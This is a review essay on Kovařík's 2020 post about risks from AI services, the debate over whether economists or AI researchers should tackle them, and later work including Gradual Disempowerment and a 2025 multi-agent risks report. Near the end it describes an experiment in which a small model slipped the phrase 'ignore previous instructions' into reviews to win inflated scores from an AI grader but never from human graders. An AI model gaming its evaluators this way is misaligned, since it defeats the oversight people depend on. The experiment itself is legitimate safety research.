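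These results support Ngo's view that coordination has a large overhead, but they also show that good rules can sometimes remove it. The comparison somewhat favors the coordinator, which had every user's request from the start. People with competing interests may not want to share an agent, or may not trust it. If they are willing to share one, the better results give them a reason to merge their separate services, which is a version of the economic pressure Kovařík asked about.

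### Maintenance, blackmail, leaks and unemployment

Little is known about how the long document treats the remaining risks, but their relevance to a study of services is fairly clear. Maintenance becomes harder as services come to depend on one another. When developers replace one service, others may still rely on how the old one behaved, including its mistakes. If a different company or public office runs each part, it may also be unclear who should repair the connection.

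A side-channel attack extracts a secret from incidental signs, such as how long a computation takes. Services constantly exchange inputs and outputs, and each connection gives an attacker another place to look. An assistant that can read its owner's email has access to plenty of material for blackmail. Drexler points out more generally that advanced services would empower people who want to do harm, but would also help others detect and defend against them. Kulveit thinks defence is itself a hard problem, because security services would have to be strong enough that nobody could overpower them, yet not become a dictatorship.

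Drexler also describes harm that can occur without a malfunction or an attacker. AI already makes games more addictive and helps spread appealing messages, whether or not they are true, and he expects enormous scope for AI systems to "please the people they harm". Such a service might satisfy its client every time, so ordinary product tests might not reveal the harm.

Unemployment is another risk that can come from services working as intended. Drexler counts it among the disruptions that raise political, legal and economic questions, because those who cause a disruption and those who suffer from it may both have legitimate interests. Kovařík deliberately included such problems in a document about AI alignment. He reasoned that mass unemployment could indirectly make people much less safe by leading to war or civil war, which seems unwise to risk while trying to finish building AGI.

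## Are these problems for AI researchers, and who has taken them up?

The April 2020 post drew 12 comments, six from Rohin Shah, four from Kovařík and two from Michael Dennis, another AI researcher. LessWrong lists only one later page that mentions the post, issue 96 of Shah's Alignment Newsletter. Apart from Shah's objections to the definitions, the comments mostly discuss whether AI researchers are the right people to work on these problems.

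### The newsletter summary

In a short opinion accompanying his draft summary for the newsletter, Shah wrote that he had expected questions specific to AI but had found a very broad list that included unemployment and blackmail. Kovařík worried that readers would conclude the long document contained no technical problems. He named some, such as preventing correlated failures and the unwanted appearance of agency, but granted that people could argue about whether these were specific to AI.

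The newsletter went out before Shah saw the reply. He apologised, accepted the point about technical problems and edited the copy on LessWrong. He rearranged the summary so that it no longer seemed to revolve around the abstract model, and added correlated errors to the examples in his opinion. He also explained that he did not think the problems were unimportant, only that work on something so broad should draw on many fields and was not especially a job for AI researchers. The new version describes the document more fairly and also makes his objection clearer, because in the draft he had complained about the breadth of the list without saying who should do the work.

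### Economists or AI researchers?

The questions looked to Shah like parts of a larger one, "how do you design a good society that can handle technological development". He agreed that somebody should work on them, but he would not call the work technical AI alignment, and he would recruit economists or political theorists for many of the problems. He rather wished that Kovařík had written the document without AI safety researchers in mind.

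Dennis replied that, for him, this was the main point of CAIS. It turns many AI safety problems into problems of making a good society, including one made up only of AI systems. Human societies did not work well for everyone by default. People put in great effort and failed many times, and their experience might help AI societies fail less often or less badly. Shah answered that this still did not require AI researchers. Dennis disagreed because, besides setting up laws, norms and contracts, somebody has to build AI systems that treat one another as people do under such rules. He thought only AI researchers had any hope of doing that.

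Shah's argument is strongest for automation's effects on people. An economist can compare ways of supporting people who lose their jobs without knowing how the software that replaced them was trained. The argument is weaker for interactions between AI services. A contract restrains a company because the company can lose money in court and its directors care about that. An AI purchasing agent may not be restrained in a comparable way, depending on how its developers trained it, and an economist who assumed that it was could be badly wrong.

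Dennis seems to be right that the work needs AI researchers, but he goes too far in saying that nobody else could offer a useful remedy. The 2026 experiments on teams of agents by Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate both points. Social psychologists already knew about diffusion of responsibility, and any good site manager might have suggested a safety lead. But only experiments showed that mutual review, which sounds just as sensible, was unreliable.

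Kovařík suspected that Dennis and Shah had different parts of the system in mind. Dennis seemed to mean the parts that consist mostly of AI, where the work needs both AI researchers and experts in whatever is being automated. Shah seemed to mean the human parts and how they cope with automation, and Kovařík agreed that he would not look to AI researchers to deal with unemployment. He added that once AI can automate a domain, AI researchers may have to deal with problems that previously had nothing to do with AI. His position is the most convincing of the three, and it implies that Shah's division of labour becomes less accurate as AI takes over more work.

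Kovařík also asked whether Shah meant that technical alignment researchers should mostly work on other problems. Shah answered, "Kind of." Kovařík doubted that this followed. If AI never turns into an agent-like AGI, he asked, how does surviving it without losing a good part of what humanity could have achieved differ from designing a good society that can handle more and more automation? He said he did not fully endorse what the question implied.

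If there is no difference, Shah is right about what kind of work this is. But the work is also meant to prevent a catastrophe, so its resemblance to economics would not be a good enough reason for alignment researchers to leave it alone. The question also assumes that the AI never turns into an agent-like AGI. Ensuring this is a technical problem that political theorists can't be expected to solve.

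### Borrowing from other fields

The post had already proposed passing some of the work to other fields. Kovařík expects many problems with AI services to be automated versions of problems long studied elsewhere. If a city automates its police, for example, parts of the law become relevant to AI. He suggests that people who know both AI risk and one of these fields write down how the two connect, so that alignment researchers don't reinvent what lawyers already know. They could also identify what is new when an old legal problem appears in a system of services, and tell lawyers about it. This would take some work off alignment researchers and might steer the other field towards questions with more long-term impact.

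AI ethics is his prime example of a field where this could achieve a lot, but he warns of three risks. One is "idea inoculation", where people who first hear a weak version of an idea dismiss a stronger version later. Another is that a clumsy approach could damage the reputation of AI risk research. The third is the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each decide alone to act, the one who most overestimates the benefits will probably go ahead, even when the others have good reasons to hold back. He thinks only people who are experienced at communicating ideas at this level, and well placed to do so, should try.

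This makes Shah's advice harder to follow than it sounds. Before economists can take over a problem, somebody has to explain it to them, and a bad explanation may be worse than none. At least at the start, explaining it well requires people who also understand AI.

### A group in Prague and a post about middle managers

In 2022 Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak started a research group at Charles University in Prague. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, they write that there is a separate alignment problem at every boundary between systems with different goals. Researchers usually study only one boundary. For example, they try to align the first powerful AGI with its creators and assume the AGI will then sort out politics. The group thinks there is a significant chance that the problems interact strongly. An AI that is very good at persuading people could do exactly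 what its owner wants and still disrupt politics for everyone else. If the problems do interact, it would be a mistake for AI researchers to work on the AI half and economists to work separately on the social half, because a solution to one half could change the other.

In its project on ecosystems of AI services, the group assumes that no single agent has enough power to take over. In another project, it looks for mathematics that describes how a composite agent, such as a company, relates to the agents inside it. Game theory mostly covers agents on the same level, such as two rival companies, and is much less useful when a company and one of its teams compete for the loyalty of the same employees. The group credits sociology, economics, political science and evolutionary biology with partial or informal answers. It works inside an institute with experts in statistical physics, evolutionary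 biology and cultural anthropology.

Kulveit and Gavenčiak credit Drexler but don't mention Kovařík's post. Kulveit had belonged to Kovařík's group, and the announcement thanks another member, Chris van Merwijk, for comments. These connections and the shared starting point do not show that the post influenced the programme.

One commenter objected that the boundary between AI developers and a single AI looked far more difficult and lethal than all the others. This would support Shah's conclusion that alignment researchers should leave the good society to others, but for a different reason, namely that they have more urgent work.

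Kovařík returned to the subject in about 2023 with *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition*. It builds on *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, in which the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that organisations become more deceptive and less connected to their original goals as they add layers of management. In Kovařík's description, only people at the very top and bottom are in touch with reality, everyone in between tries to look good to their direct supervisor, and feedback makes the distortion grow faster than the number of layers. He conjectures that something similar happens when people automate jobs with AI.

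Kovařík thought that people had so far mostly automated single tasks, in short chains with a person in the loop, and that the software had mostly copied what people would have done. Machine learning was changing this. Some companies already used it to screen job applications, and some applicants were starting to use language models to polish their CVs. He asked what would happen once most such exchanges had a black box on both sides, and once longer chains handled poorly specified tasks with unclear feedback on the overall result. The post contains no data, and he estimated that 95% of its value was in the two-sentence summary at the top.

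In a later post, Kovařík says that "in a sane world with lots of time" he would hand the question to game theory, mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired result) and many other fields. This resembles his 2020 proposal, though he does not mention it. LessWrong files the later post under its tag for AI services, which gained only 15 posts over roughly four years.

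The comments on the later post suggest that a theory about people may not transfer easily to AI. Companies have layers of management partly because one person can manage only about a dozen others. A manager commented that language models might let a director handle twelve teams instead of six, which would keep organisations flatter. Another commenter pointed out that a fully automated manager might attend unlimited meetings, although other bottlenecks would remain. With fewer layers, Raemon's mechanism would have less to act on. A third commenter guessed that the problems with AI would be so different from human office politics that it would be better to study them from scratch.

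### Two papers from 2025

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a detailed case for treating the good society as a matter of survival. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI trying to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they cannot neglect them completely. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

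If AI does most of this work better than people, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of the money on lobbying, so the damage can spread. Eventually people might be unable to affect what happens or even get what they need to live.

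This argument doesn't depend on an agent-like AGI. If it is correct, the two halves of Kovařík's question are nearly the same, and unemployment looks less like a separate matter for economists. One obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving the money to people who have lost their jobs, would make the state depend much less on its citizens for revenue while they depended heavily on the state. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenues and become less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

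Kulveit and colleagues partly agree with Shah about who should do the work. They call for economics, political science, sociology, anthropology and other fields, and some of their proposals would suit an economist, such as measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. But they think existing work on alignment focuses too much on individual AI systems, and work on institutions too much on people. They suggest fundamental research into "ecosystem alignment", which would cover both, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Kulveit is the first author. Kovařík and Dennis are not authors, and the references include neither the 2020 post nor Drexler's report.

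All three of them did work on a report that appeared a month later. In it, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete, as in a market. The report then lists seven factors that can lead to such failures:

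- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't
- network effects, where small changes to agents or their connections have large effects on the group
- selection pressures, which favour undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops among agents that adapt to one another
- problems of commitment and trust
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that its members lack
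- multi-agent security, which covers new kinds of attack and vulnerability

Two of the report's experiments support different sides of the 2020 dispute. In the first, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. A traffic authority would immediately recognise the problem and know that all drivers must move to the same side.

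The second experiment needed more knowledge of AI. The researchers trained a small language model on 120 texts mentioning that a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it used the trick successfully about 4% of the time and received a score of 1,000. It never tried the trick when told that people would do the scoring. The researchers had planted the idea in the training data, so the 4% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice. But the experiment shows that an AI inspector can have weaknesses that experience with human inspectors would not reveal.

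Hammond and colleagues take a position close to Kovařík's. They write that the seven factors are "not specific to AI systems", but that AI differs enough from people and companies to change both the problems and the possible solutions. For example, one AI agent could in theory read another's code, or run a copy of it to see how it would behave, before deciding whether to trust it, which people can't do with each other. In theory this can reduce the losses that mistrust causes, but when they wrote, nobody had studied it with agents in real strategic situations.

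That example comes from the section on commitment and trust, which Kovařík co-led. Kulveit led the section on emergent agency, and Dennis advised on several others. Nisarg Shah, who led the section on ethics, is not Rohin Shah. The report has 44 authors and states that they do not all endorse everything in it. It cites Drexler on AI services, but the only works by Kovařík in its references are two papers on game theory, so it does not show that the 2020 post had any influence either.

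Other researchers have begun to use the 2025 report. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion among cooperating AI agents, cites it alongside a 2026 paper by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, "Mapping human anti-collusion mechanisms to multi-agent AI". The title of the latter paper is close to Dennis's 2020 proposal to learn from how human societies deal with such problems and apply the lessons to AI.
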